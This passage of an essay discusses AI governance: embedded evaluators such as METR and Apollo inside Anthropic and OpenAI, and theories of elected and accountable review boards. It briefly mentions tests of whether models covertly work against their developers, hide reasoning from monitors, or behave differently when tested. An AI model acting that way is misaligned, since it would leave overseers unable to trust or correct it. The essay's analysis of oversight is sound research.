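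In November 2020, an FDA committee considered whether a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced plaques in the brain, a ground the FDA hadn't asked the committee to consider. Three members resigned, and the manufacturer, Biogen, announced in 2024 that it would abandon the drug. The committee may well have had better judgment than the officials, but the law gave the decision to the FDA, so the FDA didn't have to follow the committee's advice. The members could still object that the FDA had changed the question after hearing their answer.

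### METR's team at Anthropic

An FDA committee mostly sees what the drug company and the agency give it. Embedded evaluators are supposed to find their own evidence inside the AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

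Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic can't see the team's work.

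METR had much less freedom when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post about the results, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Readers couldn't know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards.

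Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six researchers could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They probably can't check everything, as he says, but if METR can choose what to examine without warning, Anthropic's staff have a reason to be careful everywhere. A more important difference is that bank examiners work for the state, which can punish the bank.

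### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators similar access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi quotes their terms at length:

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
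| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |

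These are serious investigations by respected groups, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches the team, it must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

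None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. The assessors may therefore learn a great deal about the models but little about how OpenAI decides to release them. Transluce may learn more about those decisions through a second assessment, which it and OpenAI intend to begin in early 2027. That assessment would cover how test results inform release decisions.

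Having four assessors also doesn't bring the benefit Condorcet described, because they are answering different questions. If Apollo misses a sign that a model is hiding its behaviour, no majority can outvote it. Two groups with separate access to the same training run would be a better safeguard against one group's mistakes, though they would cost more and expose more of OpenAI's secrets.

### Who selects the evaluators and who pays them

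Both companies choose their own evaluators. AI companies are well placed to recognise skilled evaluators, but have a reason to prefer ones who are also lenient. METR doesn't look like a lenient choice, since its staff had just helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But the companies also keep some control after choosing. OpenAI can approve individual team members in many cases, according to Mother Jones, and Anthropic will decide whether SecureBio gets more access. An evaluator who wants to come back next year has a reason to be tactful. Officials in Bell's meritocracy also have to please the people who promote them, but they aren't usually investigating those people.

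AI companies give METR free access to their models, but its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can therefore offend an AI company without losing its funding, though the company could still end its access.

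Anthropic announced in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that its other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work itself, although the company said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

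Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help large organisations adopt Anthropic's Claude models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, Accenture would have a harder time selling it.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might count as financially independent because it is very large and has many other clients. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, The Straits Times reported. Accenture would fail that stricter test. Faculty's staff may be excellent testers, but authority based on merit requires judgment that would improve Anthropic's decisions, and a skilled tester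 with a reason to soften bad news might not provide it.

### What stays hidden

Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. The first two exclusions hinder METR little, but the third could matter a great deal because some architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic reportedly says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but it still decides when they do.

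Evaluators can help readers by marking which of their conclusions rest on nonpublic evidence. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on nonpublic evidence, so that readers know which ones they can check themselves and which ones they have to trust METR on.

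Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours and from employees who misremember. But suppose an engineer says a team skipped a safety test because of a deadline. There might be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would have to confirm the embarrassing fact itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which at least tells readers that something is missing.

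Employees may also be afraid to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration on safety. All three criticised the new agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week there he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. The three have a grievance, and outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, they could make engineers more cautious about talking to Apollo.

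Evaluators also have to decide when to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to fix flaws too, because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when a finding concerns the company's conduct, such as a skipped test, since there may be nothing for attackers to exploit.

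### What deployers know

Even an evaluator who saw everything inside an AI company would know little about the places where customers use its models. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation deploying a system often knows the relevant context better than the developer does. If a hospital uses an AI agent to manage prescriptions, for example, the developer knows how often the model makes mistakes in tests, but the hospital knows which patients are on the ward, who normally approves a change of dose, and what the local rules require.

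Wang accepts strong controls before release because developers and outside testers can often see dangerous capabilities earlier than customers can. After release, Wang thinks the deployer should have the final say over important actions, such as sending confidential data to another company or changing a live computer system.

Part of the evidence is a comparison of official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, which mostly give deployers substantial responsibilities. That is good evidence of whom governments hold responsible, but it doesn't show that deployers judge better. Wang also uses the comparison to promote a particular system for approving and recording AI agents' actions, so the choice of criteria deserves some suspicion. One criterion is how well a governance system handles software from several vendors, which has little to do with who should have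 authority.

Wang also argues that deployers should decide because they bear the consequences. This argument is separate from the one about merit, since people can bear the consequences of a decision without being good at making it. It also applies only partly to the hospital, because a wrong dose that might lead to a lawsuit against the hospital might also kill the patient.

The argument from knowledge is stronger, but it also has limits. A hospital may know its patients well but not know that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, which METR or Apollo might discover. An evaluator inside the developer could therefore have valuable advice on whether hospitals should use the model at all, but almost none on whether a particular ward should let it change a dose without asking a nurse.

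## Authority based on election and representation

Election is an obvious answer to Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss, because voters can put someone in charge without showing that the person knows more than everyone else. There are two quite different arguments that elections confer authority. One is that voters authorise the person who decides for them, and the other is that giving everyone an equal say is the fair way to settle a disagreement.

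### Authorisation and equal say

The authorisation argument goes back to the English philosopher John Locke:

1. People can bind themselves by consenting to something.
2. When they join a political society, they consent to let the majority decide for it.
3. So if the majority chooses someone to make a decision, even those who voted against that person have a duty to comply.

Locke thought a society has to move in the direction of the greater force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more attractive reading, on which the larger number should prevail because people are equals. The argument also assumes that people consented to join their state. This premise is weak, since few ever did and leaving is expensive. Someone who voted for the losing side also lives under a decision they rejected.

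Locke believed that a majority could choose a monarchy. If he was right, the public could vote once to authorise a board whose members then pick their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality rather than consent. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he explains that people disagree about justice even when they all sincerely want to treat each other as equals, and that they are biased judges of other people's interests. People can see that society is treating them as equals if everyone has an equal say, but if one group imposes its own view of equal treatment, the rest can't. Someone who disobeys a democratic law because they think it is unjust is claiming that their judgment counts for more than their fellow citizens'.

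The same principle limits what a majority may do. A majority loses its authority if it clearly violates basic rights, or if one group loses almost every vote.

Equal say might also bind people whom Raz's account leaves out, such as an executive who judges releases better than the board does. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, calls such cases "authority gaps" and asks whether a law's democratic origin could fill them. If it can, the executive still has a reason to comply, because ignoring the decision would put them above everyone else who had a say in it.

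### Boards that advise a private company

Neither argument applies easily to a company's review board. If the residents of a town elected a committee to review OpenAI's releases, OpenAI would have no duty to obey it, because the company never agreed to obey it and no legislature gave the town that power. Even an elected board needs the company or the state to give it power.

Election could give a board grounds to accept risks on other people's behalf, which a company can't grant. If a hospital's community had helped to elect the board, the board could claim to have accepted, on that community's behalf, the risk of an attack. Election would therefore matter most when a board approves a release.

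A board that can only advise gives no orders for voters to authorise. If it were elected, though, it could still claim to speak for the people at risk when telling a company that they don't accept a release. An unelected evaluator such as METR can't make that claim, however good its tests are.

Christiano's argument for equal say applies most clearly to what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests depend on nearly all of everyone else's. People then have roughly equal stakes in how the group develops. He thinks many modern states come close because so much depends on their laws, schools and courts. A company doesn't, since an engineer can change jobs and most outsiders care little about its office policies. But how much risk strangers should bear is much more like a question of law. The argument therefore supports letting a legislature set the limits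 on risk, but it doesn't require an election for every board that applies them.

### Who would vote

Shareholders already elect directors at most companies, but they vote by the share rather than by the person. They also profit from a successful release, so they are an odd choice to represent the people it endangers.

If users elected the board, the voters would know the product, and some would depend on it. But an attack made possible by a model could harm a hospital that had never used it. If the citizens of one state elected the board, the voters would include many non-users, and the state already runs elections. If that state were the United States, though, people elsewhere would bear risks that American voters had accepted, or lose access to models that American voters wanted to restrict.

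According to the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence any collective decision that affects them. Fung and Gray (2024) attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity in *The All-Affected Principle*. It is less simple to apply when someone has to draw up a list of voters. A group can't settle its own membership by a vote, because it would first have to decide who could take part in that vote.

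Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, showed that the principle is circular on its obvious reading, which gives a vote only to the people a decision actually affects. Nobody can list those people until the decision is made, and the decision may depend on who is on the list. For example, if a board considers offering a medical model abroad and refuses, nothing changes for foreign patients, so on this reading they had no claim to a vote, even though they lost a possible treatment.

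Goodin concluded that the franchise should include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This means giving virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Goodin accepted this as the ideal, though many people treat it as a reason to reject the principle. Goodin (2011) later argued in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy would place some limits on what people vote about, but none on who votes.

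Leaving foreigners out of decisions about frontier AI is harder to excuse than leaving them out of decisions about a town's parking rules, which hardly affect them. Someone in one country can use a model to attack a hospital in another, and in June 2026 an American order cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere. A board that can approve, restrict or forbid such models could affect people in every country, so on Goodin's reading its electorate is everyone in the world.

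Giving some people more votes on a given issue might make a world electorate fairer. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a rule that weights votes by how much a decision affects each person, and a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power and let them choose how to spread it across issues. The first would need an official estimate of who is at risk, which is one of the main things people disagree about in AI. The second would not need that estimate, but people who think the danger is remote would use their votes on other issues.

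No weighting of votes helps people who can't vote at all. Tännsjö defends the all-affected principle in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* by arguing that nobody can affect people who live several generations from now, so their absence doesn't violate it. The claim is controversial, and it doesn't apply to today's children, who may live with AI longer than any voter.

Christiano offers a more practical route. He thinks Europeans or Mexicans ought to have some say in what happens in the United States, but that for now they should have it through negotiation between governments. This works only if the governments represent their citizens and don't take unfair advantage of each other. Britain regained its access to new models in October 2026, but a country with less to offer Washington might not have.

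### Facebook's user votes

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook experimented with letting users vote on changes to its terms of use and privacy policy. Under the rule, as reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, Facebook would hold a vote if more than 7,000 users posted substantive comments on a change, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part.

Turnout was far below 30% in both of Facebook's governance votes. The company won the first (ABC News, *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*) and lost the second (Benton Institute, *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

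| Vote | Users | Voters | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 87% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 88% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |

The changes put to a vote in December included an end to voting. Giving the company's reasons in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Facebook vice president Elliot Schrage (2012) argued that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the number of comments over their quality, and noted that Facebook was now a listed company that answered to regulators around the world.

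Users had a week to vote, and 589,141 of them chose to keep the old documents. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) put turnout at just under 0.07%. The vote would have bound Facebook only if about 300 million people had taken part, some 450 times as many as did. An outside auditor confirmed the count, and Facebook adopted the changes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) said the company had made substantial efforts to get people to vote, through emails and their news feeds, and had already clarified some of the proposals in response to users' comments and talks with regulators.

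A turnout condition is reasonable in principle, because it stops a small, organised group from deciding for everyone else. The 589,141 people who voted against Facebook's changes were only about 0.06% of users. But Facebook also chose what would happen if turnout fell below 30%. Its rule let the company go ahead with the changes, so anyone who ignored the email in effect helped the company. If the rule had instead kept the old documents in force unless 30% voted, the same ballots would have blocked the changes.

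Facebook followed its own rules, which made a low-turnout vote only advisory, so users have little to complain about on the authorisation argument. They have more to complain about on the equality argument because, although each had one vote, the company wrote the question and set the threshold. The privacy group EPIC had urged Facebook to withdraw the proposal. EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) reports that in 2009, before the first vote, the company withdrew new terms of service after 150,000 users formed a protest group. Those protesters succeeded even though they had no formal power and were far fewer than the people who voted against the changes in December 2012.

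### Four ways to represent the public

Users voted directly on Facebook's rules. A review board has members, and there are at least four ways to connect them to the public.

| Form | What it authorises | How members leave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct election | Members to decide for the voters on one subject | Voters replace them | Low turnout, and campaigns that need money |
| Appointment by elected officials | Members to act within the officials' mandate | Officials dismiss or don't reappoint them | Few people choose a president because of AI appointments |
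| Seats for stakeholder groups | Each member to speak for one group | The group replaces its member | Unorganised people get no seat |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Nothing by itself, since nobody chose them | Their term ends | Members depend on the organisers for information |

Some American states elect the officials who regulate electricity companies. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in 2003 that a separate election makes regulators more responsive to voters. In an election for governor, people vote on taxes, schools and crime, so a governor can appoint regulators who favour the industry without losing many votes. Besley and Coate found lower electricity prices in the states that elected their regulators. In November 2025, after electricity bills had risen several times, voters in Georgia replaced two of the state's commissioners. Voters see their electricity bills every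 month, but an AI board might make bad decisions for years before anyone outside noticed.

In 2000, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, one for each region. About 34,000 people voted, out of several hundred million online. ICANN abandoned direct elections two years later. A global vote is possible, but the voters may not represent the world well.

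Appointment gives members a mandate without requiring them to campaign, but it also gives politicians power over them. US law lets the president remove a member of the National Transportation Safety Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certifying timber, uses the stakeholder model. It divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting weight. An AI board could have seats for developers, business customers, workers and safety researchers. Whoever chose these groups and divided the seats among them would determine much of what the board decided, since a board with three seats for industry and one for workers will make different decisions from one with three for workers and one for industry.

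Choosing citizens by lot avoids campaigns and party patronage. In 2016, Ireland's government convened an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair, which recommended allowing abortion in much wider circumstances. Parliament then called a referendum, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly gave politicians a considered opinion from people much like the electorate, but the authority to change the constitution came from the referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens proposed a new voting system, which failed in a 2005 referendum because it won about 58% of the vote and needed 60%.

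Meta used a related method in 2023, when it asked roughly 1,500 people in four countries to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. A panel like this could advise on how much risk people would accept for a useful model, a question evaluators have no special skill at answering. It would be a poor judge of whether a particular test was any good.

### What people regard as legitimate

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues expected people to prefer juries of their fellow users to panels of experts. They recruited American Facebook users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept 93 responses. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, drawn from a pool of nine contentious posts. The researchers attributed each decision to a different source: a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of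 users. They had actually assigned the decisions at random.

Participants answered five questions about trust, fairness, satisfaction and support for the process, which were combined into a scale with a range of 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.81 points above algorithms and 1.68 above juries. They also scored about one point above contractors, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Many participants worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs. The experts did well even though participants knew almost nothing about who they were or how the platform had chosen them.

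Agreement with the decision mattered far more. The model estimated a gap of about 7.4 points between people who disagreed most with an outcome and those who agreed most. One of the five questions asked about satisfaction with how the process handled the decision, which probably inflates the gap, but the researchers found consistent results when they analysed the questions separately. The sample was also small and better educated than the US population.

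A much larger experiment found that several qualities increase confidence in international organisations. For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents read a short positive statement about an organisation, such as that it met in public, before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group rated it without a statement.

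| Quality in the statement | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Helps democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant across the whole study, but only five were significant for the International Monetary Fund, two for the United Nations' work on security, and none for its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people expect more from more powerful organisations. If that is right, a board that can stop a release would have to meet higher standards than one that only publishes reports.

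Neither experiment included an elected body. Surveys about AI tend to ask about governments and companies rather than review boards. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. An American board that claimed to act for the world would start with a serious trust problem, though these answers may partly reflect people's general views of each country.

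Pan and colleagues' experiment helps show why such results can't settle who is entitled to decide. The decisions were random, yet participants thought better of the process when they got the outcome they wanted. A company could likewise raise its board's ratings by making popular decisions. The small effect of an equal say doesn't refute Christiano either. He argues that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals, and this requirement doesn't depend on how much confidence equal treatment gives them.

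### Elections and rare disasters

Even someone who accepts both arguments for election might not want an elected AI board. Suppose a lenient board creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of no catastrophe during a four-year term is about 96%, so a lenient member can usually seek re-election with a record of popular releases and no catastrophes. If every board were this lenient for 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 40%.

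There is some evidence that voters reward this sort of neglect. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for federal spending on relief after a natural disaster but not on preparation before one, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Campaigns would make matters worse for an AI board. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched a network of political action committees, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, and they would have an obvious reason to spend it on an election for the people who can block their products.

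This is close to Majone's case for independent trustees. It is a good reason not to make board members campaign, but a much weaker reason to leave the public out. Members with long terms can be complacent too, and voters can't replace them. Christiano accepts some undemocratic institutions, such as courts that strike down laws, but only where there is good evidence that they protect people's rights better than democracy alone does. Nobody has that evidence for AI review boards yet.

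One compromise is to let elected politicians choose the aim and an insulated body choose the means. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and an unelected committee sets interest rates to meet it. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argued that legislators should insulate an agency like this only if they can give it a clear goal that outsiders can monitor and the public's preferences are fairly settled. He also thought such agencies shouldn't make major choices about a society's values.

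AI boards would have trouble meeting those conditions. Anyone can check inflation against the target every month, but no comparable figure exists for the risk from a new model, and people disagree about how much risk a useful model would justify. If a legislature told an insulated board only to prevent unacceptable risks, the board would have to decide what was acceptable, which is the choice Tucker wanted to leave to elected politicians.

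## Authority based on accountability

Voters can't replace the members of an insulated board, but someone else can still make them explain and defend their decisions. In many countries, judges never face an election, but they have to give reasons for their rulings, a higher court can overturn those rulings, and they can lose their jobs for misconduct. If an AI review board accepted similar checks, people might have reason to respect its judgment without having chosen its members.

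### What it takes to hold someone to account

The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow definition. Accountability in his sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to. He lists seven elements:

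1. An actor has a relationship with a forum.
2. The actor has an obligation to the forum.
3. The obligation is to explain and justify something.
4. What the actor explains is its own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgment.
7. The actor may face consequences.

An AI company that publishes a long safety report is being transparent, but by this definition it is accountable only if a particular forum can question it about the report.

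When a board reviews a company, the company is the actor and the board is the forum. Anthropic's relationship with METR has most of Bovens's seven elements. Anthropic took on the obligation voluntarily, which Bovens allows. METR asks questions about the company's conduct and publishes its judgment. It can't punish Anthropic, but Bovens doesn't think the forum has to impose consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices often can't punish anyone, but they expose waste or mistreatment, and a parliament then puts pressure on the minister responsible. A board without direct control can hold a company to account in the same way, as long as some regulator, director or large customer is likely to act on what it finds.

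*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability more narrowly than Bovens does. Grant and Keohane think it always works after the fact, by exposing, judging and punishing what someone has done. In the US Constitution, impeachment is a form of accountability, but the president's veto is a check, because it stops a decision from taking effect. Bovens counts a forum's use of a veto as one of the consequences an actor may face. So when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee blocks a release, it holds the company to account on Bovens's definition, but only checks it on Grant and Keohane's.

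If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, dismissing the chief executive afterwards won't undo the harm. The prospect of dismissal might make a chief executive more careful, but it does little to prevent disasters that the executive thinks will never happen. AI companies therefore need checks before a release as well as accountability afterwards. For an oversight board, accountability afterwards may be enough when it wrongly forbids a release, because that damage is easier to repair, but a board that wrongly approves a release can do as much harm as the company.

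A board can also be the actor, which has to explain itself, while someone else is the forum that questions it. OpenAI's committee answers to the nonprofit's directors. The UK's AI Security Institute answers to ministers, and its director has had to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so it is much less clear who can ask them why they chose a particular director. None of these bodies has a known duty to explain itself to a hospital that a new model puts at risk.

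### Answering to delegators or to the people affected

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of accountability. In the delegation model, the powerful should answer to the people who entrusted them with power, and in the participation model, to the people affected by their decisions. Citizens of a democracy are usually both, so an election satisfies both models. At the World Bank the two groups differ, because rich governments control its executive board while people in poor countries live with the results of its loans. Grant and Keohane argue that the bank, which critics often call unaccountable, is highly accountable, but mostly to powerful states that the critics disagree with.

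An AI board can have the same problem. Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit directors wanted faster releases and replaced any committee member who caused a delay. The committee would be very accountable to the people who gave it power but of little use to the hospital.

Majone's idea of a trustee suggests a way to limit this problem. Grant and Keohane argue that a trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served the office's purposes. A delegator could therefore ask committee members whether they read the evidence, declared conflicts of interest and applied the agreed criteria, without being able to dismiss them for reaching the wrong answer.

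Grant and Keohane also describe seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The first four in the table rely mainly on delegation and the last three on participation. How well each would work on a review board depends on what the board could lose.

| Mechanism | Who judges | How well it works on a board without direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Well on an internal group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, at the cost of its independence |
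| Supervisory | Another organisation that oversees it | Well on the UK's AI Security Institute, but poorly on trustees who elect their own successors |
| Fiscal | Whoever funds it | Well, which is a danger if the funder is the company under review |
| Legal | Courts | Well if a statute or charter defines the board's duties, but hardly at all on an informal panel |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Poorly on most boards, which sell nothing, but better on evaluators who need clients |
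| Peer | Similar organisations | Fairly well on evaluators, who can check each other's methods |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Well, but only if the board publishes its decisions |

An outside evaluator's main assets are its reputation, funding and access, as they are for the campaigning organisations that Grant and Keohane discuss. In 1995, Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, an oil installation Shell wanted to sink, contained 5,000 tons of oil. The claim did Shell a lot of damage before Greenpeace admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount. An independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. An evaluator that wrongly called a model dangerous could do similar damage, and other evaluators would be best placed to expose the mistake.

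Grant and Keohane think that a lack of formal accountability matters less in weak organisations, because they can do less harm, and becomes more serious as they gain influence. The same applies to review boards. Concern for its reputation may be enough to keep METR accountable, but a committee that can stop a release should have to answer to someone in particular.

Each of these mechanisms also requires someone with enough power to use it. Grant and Keohane write that people who want to hold the powerful to account "need power themselves". A hospital in a poor country can't fund METR, supervise OpenAI's committee or bring an expensive lawsuit in Delaware. At best, it can complain publicly and hope that someone with more power takes up the complaint.

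### A standard for institutions that nobody elected

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) asks when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments are tyrannies and poor countries can hardly refuse. Requiring global democracy would be too demanding, because no worldwide public or electoral system exists. They want a standard that is easier to meet than justice, so that people who disagree about justice can still agree on which institutions deserve their support.

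Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy, which they call the Complex Standard, has three parts: the continuing consent of democratic states, three substantive criteria (minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity), and a set of "epistemic virtues" that let outsiders check and challenge the institution. Keohane later adapted the standard to places without strong government or genuine democratic publics. AI companies work under strong governments, but decisions about frontier models also affect people whom those governments don't represent, so it is reasonable to try the standard on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

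The committee has some democratic consent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted its role when they allowed OpenAI's restructuring, and Delaware's must receive notice of significant changes. No country outside the United States has consented. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without the consent of democratic states, although they don't require every such state to agree.

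*Minimal moral acceptability* requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all in violating the least controversial human rights. Nothing suggests that the committee does so. The criterion is meant to be easy to meet, but it would exclude a board that knowingly approved a model for organising political killings.

To meet the criterion of comparative benefit, an institution must do some good that people couldn't otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better. The committee could plausibly catch mistakes that executives miss, but there is no public case in which it stopped a release that management wanted. Jackson's proposal to let governments decide is a serious alternative, though it doesn't yet exist in a settled form.

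The institution must have *integrity*, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. Outsiders can't judge whether the committee meets this standard, because part of its remit is in the unpublished document from September 2024.

*Epistemic virtues.* The institution must produce reliable information, give it in a usable form to those who hold the institution to account, and let outsiders challenge who those people are and what standards they apply. The committee does badly on this criterion. The nonprofit's directors may get excellent information from it, but a hospital association that wanted a say in how the committee treats cyber risk would have almost no information to use.

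The last failure affects the others. Buchanan and Keohane think that if an institution persistently withholds what outsiders need to assess it, outsiders should presume that it is illegitimate. They compare it to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, since a buyer can fairly assume that something is wrong with it. OpenAI could do a lot to rebut this presumption, without revealing how to misuse a model, by publishing the committee's full remit and a short statement of reasons after each major release.

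A standard for global institutions may be too demanding when the committee only tells its own company to wait, but it is more reasonable when the committee approves a release.

Buchanan and Keohane expect campaigners, journalists and researchers each to hold a few pieces of information, so no outsider has to discover everything alone. Officials can't predict when someone will combine these pieces, which gives them reason to behave well even when they know far more than any single critic. This works better in human rights or environmental policy, where thousands of organisations collect information, than in frontier AI, where only a few evaluators have seen the evidence and most of them depend on the company for access.

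### Why a board owes people reasons

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that people who govern others must be able to explain their decisions. He is mainly concerned with companies and officials who govern through opaque computer systems. He thinks governing power must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether someone is governing them legitimately and with proper authority. They can't do this if the powerful keep their reasons to themselves.

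If Lazar is right, a board that forbids a release should explain its decision to the community as a whole, not only to the company. The board could use a private letter to tell the company what it has to fix, but the community also needs to know enough to judge whether the board used its power properly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what Lazar would require of computer systems that govern people: evidence that the training data were appropriate, that the process was robust, and that the system made the right decisions for the right reasons. A review board could similarly explain which tests it relied on and why they were good evidence, how it handled disagreement among its members, and why it found the remaining risk acceptable.

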